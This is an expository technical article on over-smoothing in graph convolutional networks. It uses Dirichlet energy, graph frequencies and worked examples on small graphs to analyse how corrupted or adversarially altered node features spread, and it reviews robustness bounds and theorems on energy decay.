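# Over-smoothing, Dirichlet energy and corrupted node features in graph convolutional networks

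## Graph convolution, Dirichlet energy and corrupted features

A graph convolutional network (GCN) is a neural network for data whose items are linked. The items are the nodes of a graph and the links are its edges. Each node has a list of numbers, called its features, and the network mixes these with the features of adjacent nodes before it makes a prediction. Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced the design in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*.

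One of Kipf and Welling's test cases was Cora, a set of 2,708 scientific papers with 5,429 citation links. Each paper is a node, and each citation is an edge that they treated as running both ways. A paper's features are 1,433 numbers that record which words it contains. The task, node classification, is to predict which of seven classes a paper belongs to when the network has not seen its label. For training, they used the features of all the papers but the labels of only 140, 20 from each class.

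Links can improve accuracy a great deal when labels are this scarce. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) gives an accuracy of 0.559 for a two-layer network that ignores the links and 0.798 for a two-layer GCN.

The mixing also has drawbacks. It spreads an error in one paper's features to the papers around it, and after many rounds it erases the differences between nodes, which is known as over-smoothing. Whether over-smoothing makes GCNs vulnerable to corrupted features depends on what the network does to signal and to error, and on what "vulnerable" means.

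### The GCN layer

One layer of the network computes

σ(PXW)

Here X is the feature matrix, with one row per node and one column per feature (2,708 by 1,433 for Cora). P is the propagation matrix. Multiplying X by P, a step called smoothing, replaces each node's features with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' features. W is a matrix of weights learned in training, which combines features within each node but not across nodes. σ is a nonlinear function applied to each number separately, typically ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The output replaces X in the next layer. In the final layer, Kipf and Welling used softmax instead of ReLU to convert each node's numbers into class probabilities.

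The propagation matrix is

P = (D+I)^(-1/2) (A+I) (D+I)^(-1/2)

The adjacency matrix A has a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. D is the diagonal matrix of degrees, where a node's degree is its number of neighbours. The identity matrix I gives every node a self-loop, an edge to itself, so that it keeps part of its own features. *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) writes the same step for a single node, weighting node i's own features by 1/(d_i + 1) and those of neighbour j by 1/√((d_i + 1)(d_j + 1)), where d is the degree. A paper with five links therefore gives its own features a weight of one sixth. The step is not strictly an average, since the weights need not add up to one.

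Wu and colleagues also removed the nonlinearity σ between the layers. The learned matrices then multiply into a single matrix W, and the network reduces to P^L X W followed by a softmax, where the depth L is the number of rounds of smoothing. Accuracy stayed comparable on many tasks. This linear version is easier to analyze because it separates the smoothing, P^L X, from the learned weights, W.

A common modification is the residual connection, which adds earlier or original features back after each round:

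X(k+1) = (1−a) P X(k) + a X(0)

The number a lies between 0 and 1, and X(0) holds the features before any smoothing. Two rounds give (1−a)² P² X(0) + a(1−a) P X(0) + a X(0), so the original features keep a weight of at least a at any depth. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026) lists the same pattern of weights for APPNP, a 2019 model that first passes the raw features through a small network and uses the result as X(0). The drawback is that a node with corrupted features also keeps at least a share a of its own error.

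### Dirichlet energy

Dirichlet energy measures how much adjacent nodes still differ. In matrix form, and as a sum over edges, it is

E(X) = tr(X^T (I−P) X) = Σ over edges (i,j) of ‖ x_i/√(1+d_i) − x_j/√(1+d_j) ‖²

where x_i is the row of features for node i, ‖·‖² adds up the squares of a row's entries, and tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Cai and Wang (2020), in *A Note on Over-Smoothing for Graph Neural Networks*, use this definition with the same P.

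For example, three nodes in a row might have a single feature with values 1, 0 and 0. The end nodes have degree 1 and the middle node has degree 2, so the scaling factors are 1/√2, 1/√3 and 1/√2. The first edge contributes (1/√2 − 0)² = 1/2 and the second contributes 0, so the energy is 0.5. One round of smoothing changes the features to 0.5, 0.408 and 0, which lowers the energy by 86 per cent to 5/72, or about 0.069.

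Energies from different papers are often not comparable. Some differ only by a constant factor. Cai and Wang sum over ordered pairs of nodes, which counts each edge twice, and then halve the result. Bison and Sperduti (2025), in *Analysis of Dirichlet Energies as Over-smoothing Measures*, don't halve the sum, and neither do Kipf and Welling in a related formula. Some authors also divide by the number of nodes. These factors don't affect whether the energy goes to zero.

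The Dirichlet energy depends on the choice of graph Laplacian, a matrix that takes differences between neighbours. I−P is one such matrix. Another is D−A, which compares features without scaling them by degree. On the three-node path, the equal features 1, 1, 1 have zero energy under D−A but about 0.034 under I−P, while the features √2, √3, √2 have zero energy under I−P but about 0.2 under D−A. Bison and Sperduti argue that I−P is the right choice for GCNs with self-loops, because repeated smoothing pushes features towards this second, degree-dependent pattern rather than towards equality. Their argument is part of a wider dispute over how to measure over-smoothing.

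Dirichlet energy can also mislead because it depends on the scale of the features. Dividing every feature by 10 divides the energy by 100, but the nodes remain as distinguishable as before relative to the size of their features. Cai and Wang acknowledge this in a footnote, where they describe the energy divided by the squared size of the features as the real smoothness.

### Graph frequencies and the low-pass filter

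Any single feature is a weighted sum of fixed patterns over the nodes, the eigenvectors of I−P. Each pattern's eigenvalue λ acts as a frequency. The larger λ is, the more the pattern varies between neighbours; *Simplified Graph Convolution with Heterophily* (2022) calls patterns with small λ "smooth" and those with large λ "rough". A pattern of unit length with weight c contributes λc² to the Dirichlet energy, and each round of smoothing multiplies its weight by 1−λ.

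The three-node path has three such patterns:

| Pattern over the nodes | Frequency λ | Multiplier per round, 1−λ |
|---|---|---|
| √2, √3, √2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, −1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| √3, −2√2, √3 | 7/6 | −1/6 |

The features 1, 0, 0 contain all of the graph's frequencies, and their energy of 0.5 comes in equal parts from the frequencies 1/2 and 7/6. One round of smoothing reduces the part at 1/2 from 0.25 to 0.0625 and the part at 7/6 from 0.25 to 0.007. Smoothing therefore acts as a low-pass filter, shrinking sharp differences between neighbours more than slow variation across the graph.

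Graph convolution is only approximately a low-pass filter. Each round multiplies a pattern of frequency λ by 1 − λ, and Cai and Wang give the range of λ as 0 up to, but not including, 2. The multiplier reaches zero at λ = 1, then turns negative and grows in size again. Wu and colleagues found that self-loops lower the highest frequency on Cora from 2 to about 1.5. A pattern at 1.5 has its sign reversed in one round but keeps half its strength, as much as a pattern at 0.5 does. The filter also has no sharp cut-off, as *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (2024) notes. Extra self-loops lower the frequencies further, but NT and Maehara (2019) warn in *Revisiting Graph Neural Networks* that too many would put everything near zero and leave nothing for the filter to separate.

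*Interpreting and Unifying Graph Neural Networks with An Optimization Framework* (2021) treats GCN propagation as a way of minimising Dirichlet energy. PX equals X − (I−P)X, which is one step of gradient descent on E(X) with step size 1/2. NT and Maehara start from noise removal instead, looking for features that stay close to the observed ones while varying little across edges. The exact solution multiplies each pattern by 1/(1+λ), which is approximately 1−λ when λ is small. They justify smoothing by explicitly assuming that the true features are low-frequency and contain enough information for the task.

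### Homophily and heterophily

That assumption is most plausible when neighbours belong to the same class. *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) defines the edge homophily ratio h as the fraction of edges that join two nodes of the same class. A graph is strongly homophilic when h is near 1 and strongly heterophilic when h is near 0. *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) gives 0.5 to 1 as the typical range for graphs called highly homophilous.

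On a heterophilic graph, neighbours in different classes can have sharply different features, and smoothing reduces that difference. Suppose the end nodes of the path belong to one class, with feature 1, and the middle node to another, with feature −1. One round of smoothing gives 0.09, 0.48, 0.09. The gap between the classes shrinks from 2 to 0.39 and changes sign. A classifier could still separate the classes if the data were clean, but with a much smaller margin. *Beyond Low-frequency Information in Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021) suggests using low-frequency signals for networks that join like nodes, and high-frequency signals, which capture how a node differs from its neighbours, for networks that join unlike ones.

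The value of h expected by chance depends on the number of classes. If edges fell at random, two classes of equal size and similar degree would give an h of about 0.5, and seven such classes about 0.14. *Graph Neural Convection-Diffusion with Heterophily* (2023) corrects for this with an adjusted ratio, (h − b)/(1 − b), where b is the sum of the squares of each class's share of the total degree. An h of 0.5 then becomes 0 with two equal classes and 0.42 with seven. The adjusted ratio is still an average over the whole graph, and Navuluru and colleagues point out that a single graph routinely contains both homophilous and heterophilous neighbourhoods.

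### Four kinds of corruption

Feature corruption is any error in the node features. If N is the matrix of errors, the network receives X + N, and in the linear version, L rounds of smoothing produce P^L X + P^L N. Because P^L filters the error as well as the signal, how much of the error remains depends on how it varies across the graph.

- Noise on every node is a small random error in each row. NT and Maehara, for example, added Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.05 to the features of three citation networks. Independent noise of equal variance has the same expected strength at every frequency. On the three-node path, one round leaves about 43 per cent of its total variance.
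- Abnormal features at a few nodes, such as a garbled record or a faulty sensor, put large errors in some rows of N and none in the others. There are no independent errors at the neighbouring nodes to average against.
- Missing values force a choice of what to put in the gap. If the choice is zero, the error is minus the true value, so it depends on the feature itself and is not random noise. Word features like Cora's raise a further problem, because a zero can also mean that the word really is absent.
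- Deliberate changes come from someone who picks N to alter a prediction, usually under some limit on its size. Such an error need not be sharp. On the path, an error proportional to √2, √3, √2 passes through any number of rounds at full strength.

### What "vulnerable" can mean

The word runs together at least three questions, and the same network can do well on one and badly on another.

Smoothing may well keep a corrupted node from ending up in the wrong class. Suppose a garbled paper has five clean neighbours of its own class, each of which also has five links. After one round of smoothing, the paper's own features carry only a sixth of the weight, and the rest comes from the clean papers.

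Graph convolution can also spread errors to clean nodes. In the same example, each of the garbled paper's five neighbours takes on a sixth of its error. A network that ignored the links would not pass on any of this error at prediction time, though corrupt training data can still harm clean nodes in any network by distorting the learned weights. The benefit to the garbled paper and the harm to its neighbours both occur at depth 1, where over-smoothing has hardly begun, so neither is evidence about over-smoothing by itself.

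Over-smoothing can bring the classes so close together that a small error may change a prediction, but the filter also acts on the error and may shrink it just as much. Whether the remaining class signal can withstand the error therefore depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variation in a representation due to class divided by the variation due to everything else. In the example with alternating classes, one round cuts the gap between classes to a fifth but the standard deviation of independent noise only to about two thirds, so the ratio gets worse. A low Dirichlet energy alone would not show this, because it does not separate class signal from error.

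These questions also need different measurements. Accuracy on the corrupted nodes measures how often they are misclassified themselves. Harm to clean nodes can be measured by comparing their accuracy with and without corruption elsewhere in the graph. Testing the role of depth requires comparing accuracy on clean and corrupted data at each depth, because a deep network that already fails on clean data has little accuracy left to lose, so it can look robust. A single accuracy figure over all test nodes mixes these effects.

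## Calculating how one node's corruption spreads

In the linear version of a GCN, L rounds of smoothing turn an error matrix N into P^L N. If only node j has corrupted features, N has a single nonzero row, δ, and the smoothed features of node i change by

(P^L)_ij δ

Entry (i,j) of P^L is therefore the exact influence of node j on node i, for an error of any size. It depends only on the graph and the depth.

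### Influence and random walks

Multiplying out P^L gives one term for every walk of L steps from i to j, where each step follows an edge or stays in place on a self-loop. A walk through the intermediate nodes v_1, …, v_(L−1) contributes

1/√((d_i+1)(d_j+1)) × 1/(d_v1+1) × … × 1/(d_v(L−1)+1)

A walk through a node with many links adds little to the influence, because that node averages over many neighbours. If i and j are more than L steps apart, the influence is zero because no L-step walk connects them.

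These weights are closely related to random-walk probabilities. Suppose a walker starts at node i and at each step either stays or moves to a neighbour, with every option equally likely. If r is the probability that the walker is at node j after L steps, then (P^L)_ij = r√((d_i+1)/(d_j+1)). The weight equals r when i and j have the same degree.

*Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (Xu, Li et al., 2018) extended this link to GCNs with ReLU. Its influence score is the sum of the absolute derivatives of one node's final representation with respect to another node's input features. Dividing each score by the total over all input nodes gives an influence distribution. The paper proved that, under an assumption about the ReLUs, this distribution equals the random-walk distribution in expectation.

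The proof uses the chain rule to split the derivative into one term per walk. Each term is a product of averaging weights, learned matrices and ReLU gates, which are 1 where a ReLU's input is positive and 0 elsewhere. The learned matrices are the same for every walk. If all the gates on a path through the network equal 1 with the same probability for every path, the gates contribute the same factor to each term on average, and dividing by the total leaves only the walk probabilities.

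The assumption of equal probabilities is strong because gates in a trained network depend on the features, so a large error can open some paths and close others. The proof also averages signed derivatives, while the influence score adds absolute values, so terms that cancel in the proof may not cancel in the score. The theorem covers plain averaging rather than P, but Xu and colleagues show that using P changes only the factor for the two endpoints. They offer heat maps for a few example nodes in trained GCNs as evidence that the theory is close to practice. The maps look much like random-walk distributions, and with residual connections they resemble a "lazy" walk that stays in place more often.

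Derivatives also describe only small changes, but corruption can be large. *Reachability is not enough* (2026) therefore defines a second measure, the average absolute change in a node's score when another node's features change in ways the task allows. For word features like Cora's, such a change might add or remove a whole word.

How fast an error spreads depends heavily on where it starts. Xu and colleagues point out that a random walk in a densely interconnected region becomes almost uniform after a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the number of nodes. In a tree-like region, the walk spreads slowly. At the same network depth, an error can therefore stay among a few neighbours if it starts in a tree-like region, or reach most of a dense core if it starts there.

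### An error on a six-node cycle

A cycle of six nodes is small enough to calculate by hand. Every node has two neighbours, so each round of smoothing replaces a feature with the plain average of three values. An error of 1 at a single node then spreads as follows:

| Rounds | At the node | One step away (2 nodes) | Two steps away (2 nodes) | Three steps away | Squared length | Dirichlet energy |
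|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/27 |
| 2 | 3/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 0 | 19/81 | 2/81 |

For the second round, nine two-step walks start at the node, and three of them end there: one stays at the node for both steps, and two move to a neighbor and return.

Over two rounds, the Dirichlet energy falls by a factor of 27 and the squared length of the error by a factor of about four, but the sum of the error stays at 1. Low energy therefore does not mean the error is gone. If the error were 1/6 at each of the six nodes, its energy would be zero and its sum would still be 1.

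The sum stays constant here because all nodes have the same degree. On other graphs, P preserves a weighted sum of the errors, where node i's error has weight √(d_i+1).

### Adding class signal to the cycle

Whether the error matters depends on the class signal at the nodes it reaches. Suppose the six nodes belong to the classes +, +, +, −, −, − in order around the cycle. Clean features are 1 for + nodes and −1 for − nodes, and a classifier predicts each node's class from the sign of its smoothed feature. An error of −c at the middle + node lowers its feature to 1 − c.

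Without smoothing, the corrupted node flips to the wrong class when c exceeds 1, and no other node changes. After two rounds of smoothing, its clean value is 5/9 and it keeps 3/9 of the error, so it flips only when c exceeds 5/3. Its two + neighbours have clean values of 3/9, because each also borders the other class. Each receives 2/9 of the error, so they flip when c exceeds 3/2.

The outcome depends on the size of the error:

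- Between 1 and 3/2, smoothing corrects the only mistake.
- Between 3/2 and 5/3, the corrupted node is classified correctly and its two clean neighbours are not.
- Above 5/3, smoothing turns one mistake into three.

The − nodes never flip. All the weights in P^L are zero or positive, so a negative error can only push features towards −, where these nodes already are. An error of +c at the same node would instead strengthen the + nodes and, after two rounds, flip the two nearest − nodes if c exceeds 3.

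The same calculation at other depths gives the size of error that each node can withstand:

| Rounds | Clean value, corrupted node | Clean value, its neighbours | Corrupted node flips above | Neighbours flip above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | never |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 1.57 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 1.11 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.46 |

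Two rounds of smoothing give the most protection, because the smallest error that flips any node is largest at that depth. By five rounds, even the corrupted node is easier to flip than it would be without smoothing. This happens because the class signal shrinks by about a third per round at these depths, while part of the error doesn't shrink at all. The claim about over-smoothing depends on this mechanism.

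The error that persists is a shift of −c/6 in all six nodes' features. A classifier could remove it by subtracting the average of the six smoothed features before taking the sign. The smallest error that flips any node would then rise with depth, from 1.2 without smoothing to 3.3 after two rounds and 3.8 after five. On this graph, depth therefore does harm because the cut-off stays at zero while all the features move. A cut-off learned from the corrupted graph might adjust to the shift, but one learned from clean data could not.

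Alternating classes give a worse result. With the labels +, −, +, −, +, −, one round of smoothing turns each 1 into −1/3 and each −1 into 1/3, and a second round restores the original signs at 1/9 of the original strength. After two rounds, an error of −c at a + node flips that node if c exceeds 1/3. It also flips the other two + nodes, each two steps away, if c exceeds 1. Each adjacent − node receives 2/9 of the error, more than the distant + nodes receive, but this pushes it further towards its own class. The error doesn't reach the remaining − node, which is three steps away.

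Smoothing has therefore reduced the error that the corrupted node can withstand from 1 to 1/3, and after four rounds it falls to 1/19. Subtracting the average does not restore the lost robustness this time. The smallest error that flips any node is 2/3 after two rounds, compared with 1.2 without smoothing.

### A bound for trained networks

A trained GCN has weights and ReLUs between the rounds, so P^L alone no longer gives the exact change. It still gives an upper limit. Let Δ_i(k) be the change in node i's representation after k layers. The ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, and multiplying by a weight matrix W stretches a vector by at most the matrix's spectral norm, ‖W‖. One layer therefore satisfies

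‖Δ_i(k)‖ ≤ ‖W_k‖ Σ_j P_ij ‖Δ_j(k−1)‖

Applying this L times to an error δ at node j gives

‖Δ_i(L)‖ ≤ ‖W_1‖ ‖W_2‖ … ‖W_L‖ (P^L)_ij ‖δ‖

The graph contributes the same sum over walks as before, and the network contributes the product of its weight norms. If several nodes have errors, their terms add up.

Whether an error can change a prediction also depends on the class margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. An error changes the difference between two scores by at most √2‖Δ_i(L)‖, so the prediction at node i stays correct if this is less than the margin. A smaller bound alone doesn't make predictions safer. For example, dividing the last weight matrix by 10 divides both the bound and the margin by 10 and leaves every prediction unchanged.

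Depth can have a similar effect. On the cycle with the labels +, +, +, −, −, −, going from two rounds to five lowers the corrupted node's influence on its neighbours from 0.22 to 0.19, which would by itself make the network slightly more robust. But the neighbours' clean values also fall, from 0.33 to 0.09, so the error they can withstand drops by more than two thirds.

Research on over-squashing, the loss of information from distant nodes, treats low influence as a defect because it suppresses a distant node's signal along with its errors. *Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more* (2025) lists Xu and colleagues' influence score as an early measure of the problem. *On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks* (2023) proves that distant nodes lose influence over each other when the network's depth is close to the distance between them.

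*Limits of message passing for node classification* (Rubin, Loomba and Jones, 2025) addresses this tension by splitting sensitivity into parts. Signal sensitivity is the response to changes shared by all nodes of a class, and noise sensitivity is the response to independent changes at each node. Changes shared within a class reinforce each other when the network combines them.

Errors can be shared in this way too. If all three + nodes on the first cycle have an error of −c, then after two rounds the outer two flip when c exceeds 1/2 and the middle one flips when c exceeds 5/7. Without smoothing, all three flip only when c exceeds 1. An error that follows the classes spreads along the same walks as the class signal, so smoothing cannot separate the two.

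### The role of degree

A node's degree affects both how much of its own error it keeps and how much it passes on. If a hub has nine neighbours with no other links, the hub gives its own features a weight of 1/10, and each neighbour gives its own a weight of 1/2. The weight between the hub and a neighbour is 1/√20, or about 0.22, in both directions.

In the first round, the hub keeps a tenth of an error in its own features, and each of its nine neighbours takes on 22 per cent, so corruption at a hub mainly affects the nodes around it. If the error starts at one of the neighbours, that node keeps half, the hub takes on 22 per cent, and no other node changes.

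The scaling by degree in P limits this harm. With a plain average, each of the nine neighbours would take on half of the hub's error. But the hub's weights under P add up to 2.11 rather than 1, so if every node had the same error, the hub's error would more than double in one round. This growth doesn't compound over repeated rounds, because the relation between P^L and the random walk implies that a node's weights never add up to more than the square root of the ratio of the largest d+1 to the smallest. For the hub and its neighbours, this limit is √5, or about 2.24, at any depth.

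In *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024) reach a different conclusion about degree, arguing that feature attacks do more damage on dense graphs because the error travels along more walks. But more walks do not necessarily mean more total weight. When all nodes have the same degree, each node's walk weights add up to exactly 1, whether that degree is 2 or 200. The total depends on how unequal the degrees are. An error on a dense graph does reach more nodes in fewer rounds, but it is weaker at each of them.

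### Orthonormal weights

Abbahaddou and colleagues define expected robustness through the probability that a random change in the features, limited to size ε, moves the network's output by more than a threshold σ. Their upper bound on that probability is

γ = (product of weight norms) × ε × (largest walk sum of any node) / σ

The proof first bounds the change in the output by a product of weight norms and walk sums, much like the bound above, although the theorem has walks of L−1 steps. It then applies Markov's inequality, by which a quantity with a small average is rarely large. The bound on the output holds for the worst change of size ε as well as for random ones. Like the bound above, γ does not include the class margin.

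The graph fixes the walk sums, so the weights are the natural thing to control. Abbahaddou and colleagues' variant, GCORN, keeps each weight matrix close to orthonormal, which means that its columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Such a matrix has a spectral norm of 1, so the product of norms cannot grow with depth. (Their theorem uses other matrix norms, which orthonormality limits only loosely.) During training, every forward pass replaces W with an approximation to the nearest orthonormal matrix by repeating the correction

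W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW))

with further terms for greater precision.

They tested GCORN on Cora with Gaussian noise of two strengths on every node's features and with an attack that uses the network's gradients to find damaging changes. The accuracies, in per cent, are averages over ten runs:

| Features | GCN | GCORN |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.2 | 78.8 |
| Noise, scale 0.5 | 68.4 | 77.1 |
| Noise, scale 1.0 | 41.7 | 57.6 |
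| Gradient-based attack | 54.1 | 71.1 |

At the lower noise level, the ordinary GCN loses 10.8 percentage points and GCORN loses 1.7. GCORN doesn't alter P, so smoothing spreads the noise the same way in both networks. Much of the GCN's loss on Cora therefore comes from its learned weights. One plausible reason is that an ordinary weight matrix, unlike an orthonormal one, can stretch some combinations of features, along with any noise in them, far more than others.

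The result also depends on how training enforces orthonormality. Parseval regularization, an older method that penalises departures from orthonormality, reached 72.9 per cent at the lower noise level, about halfway between the other two networks. The benefit also varies by dataset. On OGBN-Arxiv, a citation network of about 169,000 computer science papers, the GCN scored 66.4 per cent and GCORN 67.3 per cent under the stronger noise.

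### Generalization bounds for deep networks

Weight norms and walk sums also appear in bounds on how well robustness carries over from training nodes to test nodes. Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalization Bounds of GCNs for Adversarially Robust Node Classification*, consider an attacker who can change every node's features by up to ε. They bound the generalization gap, which is the error rate under attack on test nodes minus the error rate under attack on training nodes. For a GCN with K classes, the main term of the bound is

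(4K/γ) × Q × (√(L log 2) + 1) × (‖P‖_∞ ω)^L × (B‖X‖ + εs)

In this formula, γ is the required margin rather than a probability, ω is a cap on the norm of each weight matrix, and ‖P‖_∞ is the largest total weight in any row of P. Q is √(2n/(m(n−m))), where m of the n nodes are labelled. B is a constant, and s converts the attacker's limit into the norm used for the weights. Both depend on the choice of norm.

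The bound includes the margin and has separate terms for the effect of the attack, εs, and for learning on clean features, B‖X‖. If the attacker can change each feature by up to ε, s depends on how the first layer's weights are capped. It is 1 if the cap applies to their absolute values, and the square root of the number of features, or about 38 for Cora, if the cap applies to their squares. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend penalising the weights' absolute values to defend against this kind of attack, and the penalty reduced the gap in their experiments.

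Depth enters mainly through (‖P‖_∞ ω)^L, which grows exponentially with L when ‖P‖_∞ ω is above 1. Wen and colleagues use this to explain why stacking many layers harms GCNs. But much of the growth can come from the proof, which uses the largest row total of P at every layer. For the hub with nine neighbours, ‖P‖_∞ is 2.11 and its tenth power is about 1,770, whereas the largest row total of P^10 is at most 2.24. Wen and colleagues' bound for the linear version avoids this problem by using the row totals of P^L. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026) instead measures the normalized matrix by its spectral norm, which is at most 1, so the graph adds no exponential growth, though the weights still can if ω is large.

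The bound is also too loose to predict an actual gap, though it shows which quantities might matter. For Cora with 140 labels, seven classes, two layers, a margin of 1 and both ‖P‖_∞ and ω equal to 1, the factors in front of the last bracket multiply to roughly 7. A gap cannot exceed 1, so the bound constrains it only when the last bracket is below about 0.13.

One of these is the residual connection. GCNII, a deep GCN, connects its initial representation to every layer. It also keeps each weight matrix close to the identity, and a parameter β controls how far the matrix may depart from it. When β approaches zero and ‖P‖_∞ is at most 1, Wen and colleagues' bound for GCNII no longer grows exponentially with depth. They write that it stops depending on depth, but their formula still contains the factor √(L log 2) + 1 and, when ‖P‖_∞ is exactly 1, a sum with one equal term per layer.

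On the cycle, the residual connection protects clean nodes much better but the corrupted node somewhat less. With the labels +, +, +, −, −, − and half of the original features added back in each of two rounds, the corrupted node keeps 2/3 of its error instead of 1/3, and each neighbour takes on 5/36 instead of 2/9. The neighbours then flip when c exceeds 4.8, up from 1.5, and the corrupted node flips when c exceeds 1.33, down from 1.67.

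Wen and colleagues also measured the gap in networks of 1 to 12 layers trained on attacked features. In ordinary GCNs, it grew with depth at first, then levelled off or fell, which they attribute to over-smoothing. In GCNII and in GCNs with ordinary residual connections, depth barely affected the gap. However, the gap is a poor measure of robustness at large depths, because over-smoothing can make a network equally bad on training and test nodes, which gives a gap of zero.

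## Theorems on how Dirichlet energy falls with depth

A GCN with enough layers can give almost the same representation to every node, and three papers worked out when this must happen. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), Li, Han and Wu identified graph convolution as a form of Laplacian smoothing and proved that repeating it on a connected graph makes the features of all nodes converge to similar values. Their proof left out the learned weights, which Oono and Suzuki included along with the ReLU in *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification* (2019). Cai and Wang then reached much the same result using Dirichlet energy, which shortened the proof to a few lines for each part of a layer.

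### The limit of repeated smoothing

Without weights or ReLUs, the limit follows from the graph frequencies and their multipliers, 1−λ. On a connected graph, only one pattern has frequency 0, and its value at node i is proportional to √(d_i+1). Every other pattern has a multiplier strictly between −1 and 1. Let μ be the largest of these other multipliers in absolute value. After L rounds, everything except the zero-frequency pattern has shrunk to at most μ^L of its original size, so

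(P^L)_ij → √((d_i+1)(d_j+1)) / Σ_k (d_k+1)

Every entry of P^L is within μ^L of its limit. On the six-node cycle, where μ is 2/3, this bound is about 0.13 after five rounds and 0.02 after ten.

The formula also gives the final effect of a corrupted node. An error δ at node j changes node i's features by √((d_i+1)(d_j+1)) / Σ_k (d_k+1) times δ, however far apart the two nodes are. Summing the squared changes over all nodes gives (d_j+1) / Σ_k (d_k+1) times the squared length of δ, so errors at high-degree nodes contribute most. For the earlier hub with nine neighbours, the denominator is 28, so 10/28 (36 per cent) of the squared length remains if the error is at the hub, and 7 per cent if it is at one of the neighbours.

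On a large graph, these shifts are small. In a connected graph with as many nodes and edges as Cora, an error at a node with five links would eventually move another such node by less than 0.05 per cent of the error's size. (Cora itself has several disconnected parts, and smoothing never carries an error from one to another.)

The class signal also disappears in the limit, where each node's features are √(d_i+1) times the same row of numbers. If the final layer multiplies these features by a weight matrix and picks the class with the highest score, it picks the same class for every node. A corrupted node can then change either all the predictions or none of them.

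### Proving the energy bound

Cai and Wang's theorem covers networks with weights and ReLUs. For one layer, the bound is

E(σ(PXW)) ≤ μ² s² E(X)

where s is the largest singular value of W, which is the same as its spectral norm. The proof takes the smoothing, the weights and the ReLU in turn.

A pattern with frequency λ and weight c contributes λc² to the energy before smoothing and λ(1−λ)²c² after it. The zero-frequency pattern contributes nothing before or after smoothing. For every other pattern, (1−λ)² is at most μ², so E(PX) ≤ μ² E(X).

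Cai and Wang's printed version of this step mistakenly uses the factor (1−λ)², where λ is the smallest non-zero frequency. This is too small when a high frequency has the largest multiplier. For example, take two groups of three nodes, with an edge from every node to each node in the other group. The frequencies are 0, 3/4 and 3/2, so the printed factor is 1/16. But features of 1 in one group and −1 in the other have frequency 3/2 and keep 1/4 of their energy. *Rank Collapse Causes Over-Smoothing and Over-Correlation in Graph Neural Networks* (Roth and Liebig, 2023) gives the bound with the correct factor. The mistake doesn't affect the main conclusion, because μ is below 1 on any connected graph.

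Each edge contributes to E(X) the squared length of the difference between two degree-scaled rows of X. Multiplying by the weight matrix W stretches any such difference by at most a factor of s, so E(XW) ≤ s² E(X).

Scaling a number by a positive factor gives the same result before or after a ReLU, so the degree scaling can move inside the ReLU. A ReLU also never moves two numbers further apart, so it cannot increase any edge's contribution to the Dirichlet energy. The same argument works for the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero.

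Some other nonlinear functions can raise the energy when degrees differ. Suppose two adjacent nodes have features 1 and 2, and 1+d is four times as large at the second node as at the first. Their scaled features are equal, so the edge contributes no energy. After applying tanh, the features are 0.76 and 0.96, the scaled features differ, and the energy is positive. A bias term can also raise the energy, because adding the same number to every node changes the scaled features by different amounts when degrees differ.

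Repeating the one-layer bound over L layers gives

E(X(L)) ≤ (μs)^(2L) E(X(0))

where s is now the largest singular value in any layer. The energy goes to zero exponentially if s is below 1/μ. On the six-node cycle, this allows weights with a norm of up to 1.5.

Oono and Suzuki had bounded a different quantity, the distance between the features and the nearest multiple of the zero-frequency pattern. The squared distance is the sum of c² over all non-zero frequencies, while the energy is the sum of λc². On a given graph, each is at most a constant times the other, so both go to zero together. Using the energy makes the proof easier to extend to the leaky ReLU than Oono and Suzuki's argument, which treats the ReLU as a projection onto non-negative features.

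*Comment on "A Note on Over-Smoothing for Graph Neural Networks"* (Guetta and Hasson, 2025) likewise credits Cai and Wang with simpler proofs and better handling of nonlinearities. It describes Oono and Suzuki's work as mainly about linear networks, whereas Cai and Wang call that work the first extension to nonlinear ones.

### How fast the energy falls

The speed depends on μ, which varies widely between graphs. In a dense random graph, μ is small and a few rounds remove most of the energy. Energy falls more slowly in graphs with loosely connected groups. Cora has so many frequencies close to zero that Cai and Wang built their low-frequency test signals from its 400 lowest patterns, compared with 20 for their synthetic graphs. A pattern with a frequency of 0.01 takes 69 rounds to lose half its strength. The theorem is therefore of little use for predicting what a GCN of two to ten layers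 does to such patterns, which may include much of the class signal.

Guan and Shi (2025), in *Measuring Over-smoothing beyond Dirichlet energy*, derive a rate that shows the role of both ends of the spectrum. The energy falls each round to at most

1 − (2 − λ_max) λ_min

of its previous value, where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest non-zero frequencies. This is weaker than μ² in most cases. For the six-node cycle it gives 7/9, while μ² is 4/9. But it shows at a glance that the energy can fail to decline if λ_max reaches 2.

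Guan and Shi give an example with four nodes in a cycle, without self-loops. Two opposite nodes have feature 1 and the other two have feature 0. Each round of averaging swaps the ones and zeros, so the energy never changes. With self-loops, λ_max drops to 4/3 and the first round removes eight ninths of the energy.

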